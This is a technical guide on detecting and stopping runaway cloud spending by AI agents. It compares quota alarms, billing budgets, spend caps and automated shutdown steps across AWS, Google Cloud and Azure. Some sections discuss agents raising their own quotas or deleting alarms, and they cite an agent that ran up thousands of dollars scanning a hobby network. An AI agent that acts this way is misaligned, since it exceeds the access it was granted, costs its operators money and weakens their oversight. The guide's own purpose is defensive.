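False alarms are fairly rare, because even a refused request from a legitimate program usually needs attention. The right response is less obvious. When AWS (2021) announced that CloudTrail Insights could detect unusual error rates, it gave raising resource limits as an example of a remedy, but that would let a runaway agent keep creating resources.

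### Comparing the alarms

| Alarm | One request that fills the quota | Steady growth | A few machines left running | False alarms from ordinary scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization above 80% | Fires once the quota is full | Fires before the quota is full if the lead time is long enough | Misses them | Common if normal use is close to the quota, rare if it is far below |
| Absolute count just above normal use | Fires within minutes | Fires early | Fires if the count is above normal | Rare if use is steady, common if it varies |
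| Growth per reading | Fires within minutes | Fires only if growth is fast | Misses them, unless they started in a burst | Common |
| Anomaly detection | Usually fires | Usually fires at first, then may adapt | May come to treat them as normal | Fewer for daily patterns, common for one-off jobs |
| Quota-exceeded errors | Misses it unless the agent asks for more | Fires at the limit | Misses them | Rare |

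For most agents, the best first choice is an absolute alarm set just above normal use, and an alarm on errors is easy to add. Together they cover most of the cases in the table. A growth alarm or anomaly detection is more useful when normal use varies too much for a fixed number, although both are also harder to interpret then.

### Quotas far above normal use

A percentage alarm becomes less sensitive as the quota grows relative to normal use. If normal use is U and the alarm is set at a fraction t of the quota Q, an agent can multiply usage by tQ/U before the alarm fires. For example, if an account normally uses 40 vCPUs and has a quota of 1,920, an 80% alarm fires only above 1,536 vCPUs, about 38 times normal use. At 5 cents per vCPU-hour, the account would then cost $76.80 an hour instead of $2.

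This gap can widen unintentionally. A team may request a high quota for one large project and keep it afterwards, or the provider may raise the quota automatically as usage grows. Lowering the alarm's percentage threshold helps only until the quota next increases. The alarm would need a threshold of about 4% to fire at 80 vCPUs, twice the normal level, and a higher quota would raise the usage needed to trigger it. An absolute threshold of 80 vCPUs stays the same when the quota changes.

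Reducing the quota is better still, because it also lowers the maximum rate of spending. With a quota of 96 vCPUs, an 80% alarm would fire at about twice normal use, and the agent could never run more than 96. However, a legitimate job will occasionally have to wait for a quota increase.

### A separate account for the agent

In a shared account, an agent's machines are hard to distinguish from everyone else's. Suppose a company's website uses 300 vCPUs at night and 700 during the day. An absolute threshold has to be above 700 to avoid daily false alarms, so an agent could add 400 vCPUs at night, at a total cost of $20 an hour, without triggering it. Anomaly detection could learn the daily pattern, but normal variation in traffic would still hide a few extra machines.

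If the agent has its own account and its task needs 16 vCPUs, the team can keep the threshold at 16 at all hours. Any excess must come from the agent, so whoever receives the alarm doesn't have to work out who started the machines. The agent also can't use up the quota that the website depends on. The equivalent of a separate account is a separate project on Google Cloud and a separate subscription on Azure.

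Another reason InfoQ recommends a dedicated AWS account for each agent workload is that the company can then forbid large machine types in that account without affecting other teams. Forbidding them also makes the threshold easier to choose. If the largest machine the agent can start has 8 vCPUs, then s is 8, and the threshold no longer has to allow for a 192-vCPU machine.

This arrangement requires extra setup because every new account needs its own alarms or a link to a central monitoring account. If several agents share an account, one agent's normal work can still hide another's mistake. Even in a dedicated account, these alarms miss charges that no compute quota covers, such as calls to a language model.

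## Responses to an alarm, from raising the quota to stopping the agent

Most guidance on quota alarms recommends raising the quota, and the large providers describe ways to automate the increase. Microsoft suggests an action group that starts a small program to request more quota through an API. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* suggests a program that requests an increase once Compute Engine use reaches 80% of the quota. If a runaway agent triggered the alarm, an automatic increase lets it create more resources. The higher quota itself is free, but AWS charges for the resources that the customer then uses.

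### A loop that doubles the quota

Barking Iguana's *How to Monitor Service Quotas Before They Bind*, a study article for an AWS certification exam, describes such a loop. A CloudWatch alarm fires when utilization stays at 70% or more for two five-minute periods. The alarm starts a Lambda function that reads the current quota and requests double. In the article's example, usage is 720 against a quota of 1,000. AWS approves the increase within minutes, utilization falls from 72% to 36%, and the alarm returns to OK without anyone opening the console. This outcome is good in the example, where the growth comes from a product launch that the company had forecast.

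In the earlier example, an agent adds 20 vCPUs per minute under a quota of 1,000. Without the loop, its spending stops rising at $50 an hour. If AWS approves each request before the agent reaches the quota, the quota rises as follows.

| Usage crosses 70% after | vCPUs in use | Quota after the increase | Highest possible cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 700 | 2,000 | $100 |
| 70 minutes | 1,400 | 4,000 | $200 |
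| 140 minutes | 2,800 | 8,000 | $400 |

Each quota increase lowers the utilization ratio, which clears the alarm. The gaps between alarms also get longer, so anyone checking the console will usually see an OK status while spending rises. AWS may interrupt this cycle of alarms and increases, since large increases are likely to need human review, but the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the customer wanted the machines.

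### The providers' own quota adjusters

AWS (2025) added automatic increases to Service Quotas Automatic Management in November 2025. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, the "Notify and Auto-Adjust" mode requests a quota increase at 80% utilization and another at 95%. It omits the usual 80% notification, so the first message a team receives may report the result of an increase.

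Automatic requests for a higher quota can fail, as one did when Wittig created 50 APIs in AWS AppSync to reach a quota. EC2's on-demand quotas can rise even without this feature, because AWS increases them based on usage.

Google Cloud's quota adjuster is also optional. According to Google Cloud, it checks whether peak usage has approached the quota and, if so, tries to raise it by about 10% to 20%. The adjuster never lowers a quota, and five increases of 15% would roughly double one. It covers many CPU families, GPUs by model and the total for all regions. Once a customer turns it on, it also applies to any quotas it later supports.

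If a project is using 90 of 100 CPUs, raising the quota by 20% reduces utilization to 75%. An alert set at 80% then clears after the next daily reading of the limit.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limits for coding agents, argues that "a spend limit that cannot bind is decorative". It bases its time limit on the 75th percentile of measured turn times, because a limit based on the slowest turn would never take effect before the cap on attempts. A quota that is raised whenever usage reaches a new peak similarly fails to limit usage.

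On AWS, a team can exclude its compute quotas from automatic increases while keeping them for other quotas. On Google Cloud, a manual cap on a quota prevents the quota adjuster from requesting more. Google Cloud also offers an alert for every adjustment, which is worth turning on because an unexpected increase in a GPU quota may be a sign of a runaway agent. Anyone raising a quota by hand should first find out who is using the machines.

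### Blocking new launches first

An automatic shutdown on AWS can follow these steps:

1. The alarm starts a Lambda function.
2. The function blocks new launches by the agent.
3. It suspends the agent's credentials.
4. It sets the agent's scaling groups to zero, or prevents them from replacing machines.
5. It stops the machines that carry the agent's tag.

A CloudWatch alarm can start the function directly. AWS's *Invoke a Lambda function from an alarm* says CloudWatch retries until the call succeeds, unless the function doesn't exist or CloudWatch lacks permission to call it. The message it sends the function includes the alarm's name, account, region and new state. The function should act only if the state is ALARM, so that it doesn't shut down healthy machines when data is missing.

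Blocking new launches comes before stopping machines because AWS doesn't count stopped machines towards the quota. Suppose an agent has filled a quota of 64 vCPUs with eight machines and keeps trying to launch a ninth. Stopping the eight machines frees the whole quota, and the agent's next attempt succeeds. A block on launches is also easy to undo and leaves existing work running. *Enhancing OLAP Resilience at LinkedIn* (2026) describes the same order for database queries. When a workload has used up its budget, the system refuses new queries and may then cancel running ones, depending on its settings.

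When a user's credentials leak, AWS applies a similar block through a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3. The policy prevents the user from launching or starting machines. It also prevents them from creating users, roles and access keys, which could provide a way around the block. It doesn't prevent them from stopping machines.

A team can adapt this policy for a runaway agent. The policy doesn't cover scaling groups or RDS databases, so the team would need to add the actions that create or enlarge them. It also denies calls to language models through Amazon Bedrock, so an agent that uses the same credentials to call its model through Bedrock would stop working altogether.

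The function can attach the block to the agent's role or to its whole account. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an organization-level deny applies even to an administrator inside the account. Blocking the whole account is safer if the agent can use several roles, but it also prevents colleagues in the same account from launching machines.

AWS may take a few minutes to apply a policy change. An agent adding 20 vCPUs per minute could add 60 in three minutes, so the function should check for new machines again about ten minutes later.

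### Credentials already issued

Agents on AWS often use temporary credentials, obtained by assuming a role (an identity with a set of permissions). According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, the credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, 12 by default. AWS checks permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything to the role also applies to credentials issued earlier. If the function only blocked new credentials, the old ones could keep working for hours.

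The "Revoke active sessions" button in the AWS console is less effective here. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says the button blocks anyone who assumed the role before the click or within about 30 seconds afterwards, so an agent that renews its credentials a minute later can carry on. The deny policy should therefore stay in place until someone has fixed the agent.

Both methods affect everyone who uses the role, which is a good reason to give each agent its own. If agents have to share a role, the function can deny access by source identity, a name set when a session starts. The agent can't change this name later, and the name carries over if the agent uses its session to assume another role. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing the policy in advance, so that in an emergency the team only has to fill in whom to block.

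An agent without any permissions can't save its work to cloud storage or stop its own machines. If the burn rate is low, the function can therefore block launches immediately and wait before suspending the agent's other permissions.

### Scaling groups and tagged machines

A scaling group keeps a chosen number of machines running. If one is stopped, the group treats it as unhealthy and replaces it, according to AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*. The block on launches may not prevent this, because scaling groups act through a service-linked role (an identity reserved for an AWS service), and AWS exempts these roles from organization-level deny rules.

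Setting the group's minimum, desired and maximum sizes to zero ends the replacements but also terminates the group's machines. AWS's *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes* describes a less destructive method, which is to suspend some of the group's processes. Suspending "Launch" prevents the group from adding machines, and AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes* explains that suspending "ReplaceUnhealthy" prevents it from replacing unhealthy ones. The function can then stop the machines and keep their disks. Someone has to restart the machines or remove them from the group before resuming these processes, or the group will replace them.

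The function then stops the remaining machines that carry the agent's tag, a label such as "agent: builder-1". The agent may omit the tag, so its permissions should allow only launches that include it. AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* includes a policy that lets a user terminate only machines with a particular tag. If the function has a similar restriction, a bug in it can't stop machines without the agent's tag, such as those that run the company's website.

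The function has to check every region where the agent can launch machines, even though the alarm came from only one. It should also cancel the agent's open spot requests and its capacity reservations, which AWS charges for even when no machine is using them.

### The same steps on Google Cloud and Azure

The other providers have an equivalent for each step.

| Step | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
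|---|---|---|---|
| Start the program | The alarm calls a Lambda function | The alert sends a Pub/Sub message, which starts a function | The action group calls an Azure function |
| Block new machines | Deny launches to the agent's role or account | Deny launches to the agent's service account, or lower the quota | Remove the role that lets the agent create machines |
| Suspend the agent | Deny everything to its role | Disable its service account | Disable its service principal, or remove a managed identity's roles |
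| Deal with groups | Suspend processes, or set the size to zero | Set managed instance groups to zero | Set scale sets to zero |
| Stop machines | Stop by tag | Stop by label | Deallocate by tag |

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says a policy change typically takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 or longer, while a change in group membership can take hours. The function should therefore name the agent in a deny policy instead of removing it from a group. It can also request a lower quota, which *Implement common use cases* says customers can do for a project, a folder or an organization.

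On Azure, an alarm can stop machines through the same route Microsoft suggests for automatic quota increases, with a different program at the end. That program has to deallocate each machine, which releases the hardware, because Azure keeps charging for a machine that is only shut down from inside its operating system. Deallocated machines still count towards the quota, so, unlike on AWS, stopping them doesn't make room for new ones.

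### Stopping or deleting

Stopping a machine ends the charge for computing and normally keeps its network disks, which still cost a smaller amount. Stopping the machine also erases its memory and may erase data on disks inside the physical server. Large GPU machines often use such disks for temporary files, so a training job may lose all progress since it last saved elsewhere. Deleting the machine usually destroys its main disk too, including logs that could explain what the agent was doing.

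Both actions release the hardware. When GPUs are scarce, a team that stops a legitimate job may be unable to restart it for hours or days because the provider has no machines free. A reservation would hold the capacity, but the team would keep paying for it. Shortages are rarely a concern for ordinary machines.

In a shared account, a wrong tag can also cause the function to stop a production server. Even blocking launches can do harm if the block covers the whole account, because engineers then can't start replacement servers by hand. These risks are smaller when the agent has its own account. An automatic response should normally stop machines and leave deletion to a person, because stopping a machine removes most of the cost and is easier to reverse than deleting it.

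### Waiting for a person's approval

A person can check things the function can't, such as whether a colleague started an unusual but legitimate job. However, the machines keep costing money until that person responds. At $600 an hour, an 8-hour overnight wait costs $4,800.

Suppose launches are already blocked, so the burn rate is no longer rising. Let p be the probability that the alarm is a real runaway, B the burn rate, R the wait for approval in hours and H the cost of stopping a legitimate job. Automatic stopping has the lower expected cost when

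p × B × R > (1 − p) × H.

If half of these alarms are real and stopping a legitimate job would destroy six hours of work at $600 an hour, H is $3,600 and the break-even wait is six hours. A team could then ask for approval during the day and stop the machines automatically at night. Saving the job's progress every half hour makes automatic stopping much safer, because it limits H to $300 and lowers the break-even wait to 30 minutes. The estimate leaves out the time needed to find new GPUs, which can make H much larger.

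The plan also needs a rule for when nobody answers. In *SPOQ*, a method for coordinating several coding agents, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) recommend a time limit on requests for human help, after which the agent skips the task, aborts it or proceeds as best it can. They also suggest passing the request to a second person. For expensive machines, stopping is the better default, because a paused agent's machines still cost money.

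### Graduated responses

A team can start with mild measures and add stronger ones if the problem continues. Carbowitz and Kumar recommend a warning at 80% of a limit, throttling at 90% and a halt at 100%. Their limits apply to tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the cost of model calls. In one of their projects, an agent ran the same installation command more than 100 times and used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed.

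These percentages work less well for a cloud quota, because launching a single large GPU machine can push utilization past the first two stages at once. Once the function has blocked launches, utilization stops rising, so an alarm at a higher percentage will never fire. Stages after the block should therefore depend on time.

For an agent that normally uses 16 vCPUs, the plan could look like this.

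| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 vCPUs | Notify the person on call | Automatic |
| More than 32 vCPUs | Block new launches | Automatic |
| No reply within 15 minutes of the block | Suspend the credentials and stop tagged machines | Automatic, unless someone extends the deadline |
| The next working day | Delete machines that nobody needs | A person |

The function needs its own timer for the third stage, because CloudWatch doesn't normally repeat an alarm's action.

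Throttling is harder to arrange, because cloud permissions usually either allow a launch or deny it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a possible method. Each extra permission draws on a budget that refills over time, and the system revokes all the extra permissions if the budget reaches zero. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, and if it can't support a request, the owner has to decide. The method multiplies the cost of a new request by

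h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−(t − tⱼ)/T),

where t is the time of the new request, tⱼ the time of each earlier one, λ the strength of the penalty and T the time in which the penalty halves. With λ = 0.5 and T = 10 minutes, three requests made just before raise the cost of the next to 2.5 times the normal level. If the agent waits ten minutes, the factor falls to 1.75. Refused requests count too, so retrying in a loop quickly becomes expensive. To use this for machines, a team would need its own program to launch them on the agent's behalf.

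### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

The agent should have no permission to change the alarm or the program that responds to it, because it might do so even without intending to escape control. For example, an agent that receives a quota error may request a higher quota as the obvious next step, and one tidying an account may delete an alarm it doesn't recognise.

The restriction should cover everything the response depends on:

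- the alarm, its threshold and its actions
- the function, its code and the role it uses
- the deny policies and the tags on machines
- quota increases and the settings for automatic adjustment, which on Google Cloud include the permission cloudquotas.quotas.update.

On AWS, the alarm can call a function that runs in a separate account. The function still needs a role in the agent's account, and an organization-level policy can prevent the agent from changing that role. Such policies don't apply to the organization's management account, so no agent should work there. AWS also sends an event whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an alarm, and a rule can forward those events to the team.

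Approval should also be outside the agent's control. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, the model can request a human decision, but only an approver supplied by the application can make it. A team can apply this rule to quota increases and to lifting a block. The block should stay in place until the approver lifts it, even if the alarm returns to OK. On AWS, stopping the machines lowers utilization almost at once, so an automatic reset would let the agent start again.

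The response program can itself have faults. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts when an agent shared its budget with another, which could increase the first agent's allowance. It also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. Its developers fixed both faults in the next version. A team can look for similar faults by starting a few small machines in a test account, letting the alarm fire and checking that the agent can't launch more. The same test can measure the response delay.

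## Billing alerts and spending caps compared with quota alarms

A billing alert notifies someone when recorded or forecast cost passes a threshold. It can cover nearly everything on the bill, including charges that no quota restricts, but it usually arrives hours later than a quota alarm. Some billing tools can block further spending, although most rely on the same delayed data.

### Why cost figures arrive late

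A provider has to convert usage into charges before it can compare an agent's spending with a budget. Each service meters what it supplied, in seconds, gigabytes or requests. The provider then prices that usage, applies the customer's discounts and credits, and adds up the charges from every service, region and project that the budget covers.

A quota count skips the last two steps. The provider also has a strong reason to keep the count current, because it checks each launch request against the quota. No similar check depends on an up-to-the-minute bill.

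Google Cloud's guides suggest some reasons for the delay in billing data. According to *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, a budget for August keeps counting that month's costs until 2 September because some usage costs and taxes arrive late. *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a faster estimate that uses list prices and ignores discounts and credits, which suggests that working out the actual price causes part of the delay. Actual costs typically appear within a day but sometimes take longer.

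### Three billing signals on AWS

AWS Budgets compares spending with an amount the customer chooses. AWS updates the spending figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, though its best-practice guide commits only to refreshing billing data at least once a day. If an agent launches machines just after an update, the first alert may take 12 hours, or even 24.

An alert on actual cost fires only once in each budget period. If an 80% alert on a monthly budget fires on the 5th and somebody fixes the problem, it won't fire again when another agent runs out of control on the 20th, so the budget needs higher thresholds as well.

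AWS Budgets can also track usage instead of cost. A usage budget looks much like a quota alarm, but it relies on billing data, so it is no faster than a cost budget.

The second signal is EstimatedCharges, a CloudWatch metric that AWS publishes about every six hours, according to AWS's *How can I monitor daily EstimatedCharges and activate a CloudWatch alarm*. *Scenario*, AWS's guide to setting up the alarm, explains that the metric is stored in Northern Virginia but includes charges worldwide. One billing alarm can therefore cover regions that would each need their own quota alarms.

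EstimatedCharges is a running total for the month, so an alarm with a fixed threshold may react slowly in the first week. AWS suggests an alarm on the daily increase instead:

IF(RATE(m1)>0, RATE(m1)*86400, 0).

The formula multiplies by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, to give a result in dollars per day. AWS's example alarm fires at $50. But the total resets at the start of each month, which makes the change negative, and the formula replaces negative values with zero, so the alarm may miss a runaway on the first day of the month.

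AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, the third signal, models an account's normal spending and flags departures from it. AWS runs it about three times a day, but detection can take up to 24 hours because the cost data can be that late. It used to compare an incomplete day with the totals for complete days, which could hide a spike until later in the day. Since November 2025, it has compared the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on previous days each time new cost data arrives (AWS, 2025).

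Classmethod's *I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"* (2025) examined the arrival times of 91 notifications from one production account. The notifications tended to cluster at particular hours before AWS's change and were more spread out afterward. This supports AWS's description of the improvement, but the test didn't measure how long after the spending began any alert arrived.

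Classmethod also found that Cost Anomaly Detection sends immediate notifications only through an SNS topic. An email address entered directly in the service receives a daily or weekly summary, which can add most of a day to the delay. Subscribing the address to an SNS topic avoids this.

Cost Anomaly Detection has two other gaps that matter for agents. It needs 10 days of usage history before it can detect anomalies in a service new to the account, so it can miss an agent's first use of an expensive service. It also excludes third-party products sold through AWS Marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. An agent could therefore spend heavily on Claude without triggering an anomaly alert, although an AWS cost budget does include those charges.

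### Budgets on Google Cloud and Azure

By default, a Google Cloud budget sends alerts at 50%, 90% and 100% of the budgeted amount. Google Cloud doesn't specify how often it updates the cost data used for these alerts. According to Google Cloud's *Set up programmatic notifications*, a budget can also send the current cost total to a program several times a day, but the first message may take several hours.

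Two budget settings can hide a runaway agent. By default, Google Cloud subtracts discounts and credits before comparing costs with the budget, so an agent could use most of a startup's $50,000 in promotional credits while the recorded cost stays near zero. Deselecting all the savings options prevents this. The other setting, "Last period's spend", sets each budget to match the previous period's spending. If a runaway agent doubles July's bill, August's budget doubles too, much as an automatic quota increase lets an agent create more machines.

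Azure's documented delays are the longest of the three. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, cost data typically becomes available within 8 to 24 hours, Azure evaluates budgets every 24 hours, and the email normally follows within an hour. In the worst case, these add up to

24 (cost data) + 24 (evaluation) + 1 (email) = 49 hours.

With good timing, the total delay could be little more than 8 hours. According to Microsoft's *Manage costs with automation*, cost reports refresh every four hours, so a program that reads them could avoid some of the wait for a budget evaluation. But it would still depend on late cost data, and Microsoft recommends querying at most once a day.

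A new Azure subscription can take up to 48 hours to gain all the cost management features, including budgets. If a team gives each agent its own subscription, an agent could start work two days before its first budget exists. Microsoft also warns that budgets created with PowerShell, its command-line tool, don't send notifications, so a setup script should use the REST API instead.

### What a forecast alert adds

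A forecast alert fires when the projected total cost for the budget period passes the threshold. It is most useful for catching a moderate rate of spending that nobody would otherwise notice for weeks.

Suppose an account has a monthly budget of $10,000 and normally spends $200 a day. After four days, an agent leaves machines running at $12.80 an hour, which raises daily spending to about $507. Actual spending reaches the budget about 18 days later, when the machines have cost about $5,600. Once the first full day's costs appeared, projecting the new daily rate over the rest of a 30-day month would give a total of nearly $14,000. The providers' forecasts may react more slowly, since one unusual day could be a temporary peak.

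Forecast alerts use the same delayed cost data as other billing alerts, so they are slower than quota alarms. AWS also needs about five weeks of usage data to produce a forecast, which a new account for an agent won't have. On Google Cloud, forecast alerts don't work with custom-date budgets, which a team might choose for a short project. CloudWatch billing alarms don't use projections, according to AWS's *Create a billing alarm to monitor your estimated Amazon charges*.

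### The cost of delay

If B is the burn rate, D the detection delay and R the response delay, then

cost of delay = B × (D + R).

Minutes count because AWS's per-second charges have a minimum of only 60 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*.

The four GPU machines in the earlier example had 192 vCPUs each and together filled a quota of 768. AWS's p5.48xlarge also has 192 vCPUs, along with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* lists it at $55.04 an hour on demand in Northern Virginia, and Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* showed the same figure in April 2026. Four of them cost $220.16 an hour. The table assumes that someone takes 13 minutes to stop them after any alert.

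| Signal | Detection delay | Response delay | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota alarm | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | $55 |
| Billing alert after 12 hours | 12 hours | 13 minutes | $2,690 |
| Billing alert after 24 hours | 24 hours | 13 minutes | $5,332 |

Runaway resources cost about 49 times as much with the 12-hour billing alert as with the quota alarm. But if an alert arrives at night and nobody responds for 8 hours, they cost $1,769 with the quota alarm and $4,403 with the billing alert, which is only about 2.5 times as much. A team that pays for fast detection also needs a person or program to respond quickly.

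The difference is also small when the machines are cheap. If the five vCPUs in a small default quota cost 25 cents an hour in total, a 24-hour delay costs $6. A billing alert is good enough in that case, provided the agent can't also create machines in many other regions.

For a budget alert, the formula leaves out the time it takes to spend enough to reach the threshold. If A is the amount left before the threshold, L the time for the cost data to produce an alert, and nothing else is spending money, the total is

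cost = A + B × (L + R).

Suppose a company has spent $2,000 of a $10,000 budget when the four machines start, and its only alert is at 100%. The machines take about 36 hours to use up the remaining $8,000. With a 12-hour data delay and a 13-minute response, they cost $10,690 in all. A separate $100 budget for the agent would reduce this to $2,790. A smaller budget would hardly help, because nearly all of that cost comes from the delay.

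Neither formula applies to charges made in advance. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPU machines for a fixed period, and customers pay when they schedule the reservation, according to *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Before a price update due in October 2026, a system with 72 GPUs cost about $762 an hour, or $18,286 a day. An alarm can't prevent a charge that AWS has already made, so an agent should not have permission to buy these reservations.

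### What each signal covers

Quota alarms measure quantities but not prices. Holori's *p5en.48xlarge* lists another 192-vCPU machine, with eight H200 GPUs, at $63.30 an hour. If an agent replaced all four H100 machines with these, quota utilization would stay at 100% while the cost rose by 15%, to about $253 an hour.

A team can estimate the burn rate by multiplying the usage metric by a price. The H200 machine costs about 33 cents per vCPU-hour, so in CloudWatch the expression m1*0.33 converts vCPUs in use into dollars per hour. An alarm on this expression at $100 would fire when the second of these machines started. The team should use the price of the most expensive machine the agent can launch, so that any error makes the estimate too high rather than too low. The team also has to update this figure when prices or the agent's permissions change.

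Many charges come from usage that doesn't count toward a machine quota. An agent might repeatedly copy a large dataset between regions, keep hundreds of old disk images, or make model calls in a loop from one small machine. A quota alarm can help only if the resource has its own quota metric, as disk storage does on Google Cloud. Even a quota on tokens per minute limits only the rate of spending, not the total.

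A billing alert eventually includes all these charges if its scope is wide enough, but the widest scope isn't always the default or the obvious choice. For instance, a Google Cloud budget limited to particular projects leaves out charges that don't belong to a project, such as support.

A wide scope can also hide a small runaway among ordinary costs. In an account that spends $100,000 a month, running the four H100 machines for 12 hours adds less than 3% to the bill. Cost Anomaly Detection is better suited to finding such a runaway because it can analyse each service separately. It also ranks the likely causes by service, account, region and type of usage, which makes an unfamiliar charge easier to trace.

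For most agents, a quota alarm should cover expensive machines, and a billing alert should cover everything else. The billing alert can also reveal machines that the quota alarm missed.

### AWS budget actions

A budget action runs when actual or forecast cost passes a threshold, either automatically or after someone approves it. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes three types. One attaches a policy to a user, group or role to deny certain requests, another attaches an organization-level policy to an account, and the third targets particular EC2 instances or RDS databases, for example to stop them.

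The deny policies are more useful against a runaway agent because they also block future launches. The third type applies to resources the customer has selected, so an action set up in advance can't include machines the agent creates later. A company's management account also can't use a budget action to stop machines in another account, though it can apply an organization-level policy there.

Because scaling groups replace stopped machines, AWS recommends a second budget action that removes the permissions the group uses to launch them.

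AWS also offers Budget Controls for AWS, a ready-made solution that sends an email at 80% of a budget and takes the account owner's chosen action at 90%. AWS has extended it beyond EC2 to Aurora databases, SageMaker notebooks and OpenSearch clusters. The database coverage is useful because quota metrics for databases are often missing.

The gap between warning and action may be too small for expensive machines. On a $1,000 budget, the four H100 machines use up the last $100 before the 90% threshold in 27 minutes. AWS updates budgets hours apart, so spending could pass both thresholds between two updates, leaving nobody time to intervene between the warning and the action.

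### Disabling billing on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, a budget can trigger a program that removes the billing account from a project. According to Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*, this shuts down every service in the project, including free ones. It therefore stops even machines that nobody knew about, which an AWS budget action on selected machines would miss. It also stops any unrelated work in the project, so it is best suited to a project that contains only an agent's experiments.

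The budget doesn't guarantee a maximum bill, because the program acts on late cost data and charges from before the shutdown can still arrive afterwards. Google Cloud recommends setting the budget below the money available. For the four machines at $220.16 an hour, a 12-hour delay would require a margin of about $2,640.

Google Cloud's Node.js sample program disables billing as soon as cost exceeds the budget. The Python version starts in simulation mode and only writes "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" to the log until someone changes one setting. A team that copies the Python version without reading the comments would have no working shutdown.

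If someone deletes the message topic that connects the budget to the program, or removes the permission to use it, Google Cloud also doesn't report the failed delivery. But a working budget sends messages several times a day even when there is no usage, so a separate check can raise an alert if none arrives for a day.

The program needs permission to change billing, which the agent shouldn't have. After a shutdown, someone has to turn billing back on by hand. If the program runs in the project it disables, it stops working until then.

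### Google Cloud's spend caps

A spend cap is built into the billing system, so the customer doesn't have to write a program. Nambi (2026) announced a public preview of the caps in July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. Google Cloud made them generally available in November, with an API and automatic monthly resets, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

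Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Customers can set caps on four services:

- the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's AI models
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, for building and running AI applications
- Cloud Run, which runs software containers
- Cloud Run functions, which run short programs on request.

The list doesn't include Compute Engine, so a spend cap can't limit the cost of ordinary virtual machines. A cap also doesn't stop persistent resources, such as computing and storage that a service has already set up, so Google Cloud continues to charge for them.

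If a runaway agent calls its model through the Gemini API in the same project, a cap on that API can stop it from deciding to launch more machines. But the agent also can't delete the ones it has already started, so anyone notified that the cap has taken effect should check for running machines.

Google Cloud sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of a spending cap, then pauses new usage. It lets requests already in progress finish and charges for them. To act quickly, it tracks spending using estimated costs at list price where it can. A customer with a 20% discount would therefore reach a $1,000 cap after about $800 of actual spending.

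Nambi says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google had earlier introduced similar caps in AI Studio, its tool for developers who use Gemini. Those caps have a delay of about 10 minutes, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. An agent spending $60 an hour on model calls would spend another $10 in that time. The customer pays for such overruns under both kinds of cap.

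Some caps may be much slower. Google Cloud makes fast cost estimates for only "certain services", which it doesn't name, and uses ordinary cost data for the rest. Nambi's promise of a response within minutes covers AI services, so a Cloud Run cap may not be as fast.

The monthly reset can also restart a problem. During the preview, a block lasted until someone lifted it, but Google Cloud now lifts it automatically at the start of the next month. If an agent is still retrying its calls, they begin to succeed again with a full month's allowance. If someone lifts a cap early, the cap won't take effect again that month unless someone raises the amount, so a team that lifts it to finish one urgent job may leave the project without a limit for weeks.

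Nambi also announced early anomaly alerts for the same four services. The alerts compare early cost signals with a project's usual daily pattern and list the three products that contribute most to an increase. They should arrive sooner than alerts based on recorded cost, but like the caps, they don't cover Compute Engine.

### The signals compared

The times below exclude the response delay and, for budgets, the time it takes to spend enough to reach the threshold.

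| Signal | Speed | Coverage | Ability to stop spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quota itself | Immediate | Resources that have a quota | Refuses launches above the quota, but existing machines keep running |
| Quota alarm | About 2 minutes on AWS, up to 8.5 on Google Cloud, and 5 or more on Azure | Quantities of resources with a usage metric, without prices | Can start a program that blocks launches and stops machines |
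| Google Cloud spend cap | Within minutes for AI services, possibly much longer for others | Four services, one service and project per cap | Pauses new usage, but persistent resources keep running |
| CloudWatch estimated charges | New figures about every 6 hours | AWS charges in all regions | Can start a program |
| AWS Budgets | Updates usually 8 to 12 hours apart, sometimes a day | All AWS charges in the budget's scope, including Marketplace | Can deny new launches or stop selected machines |
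| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | Up to 24 hours | Unusual spending on AWS services, excluding Marketplace | Sends notifications, which can start a program |
| Google Cloud budget | Several updates a day, on cost data that can be over 24 hours late | All charges in the budget's scope | Can start a program that disables billing for the project |
| Azure budget | About 8 to 49 hours | All charges in the budget's scope | Can start a program through an action group, but doesn't stop resources itself |

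## What quota alarms would have shown in three incidents of 2026

No published account of these incidents mentions a quota alarm, so all the alarm times and savings given for them are reconstructions. Unless stated otherwise, the reconstructions assume that spending was even over the reported period. They allow 2 minutes for a CloudWatch alarm to arrive and 13 minutes for a person to respond.

### An agent on a hobby network

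DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise internet routing techniques. In May 2026, an AI agent tried to join the network to index it. The main first-hand account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a DN42 member who did not run the agent. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (tutorialoflife, 2026) draws on that post and quotes several messages from the agent and its operator.

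| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
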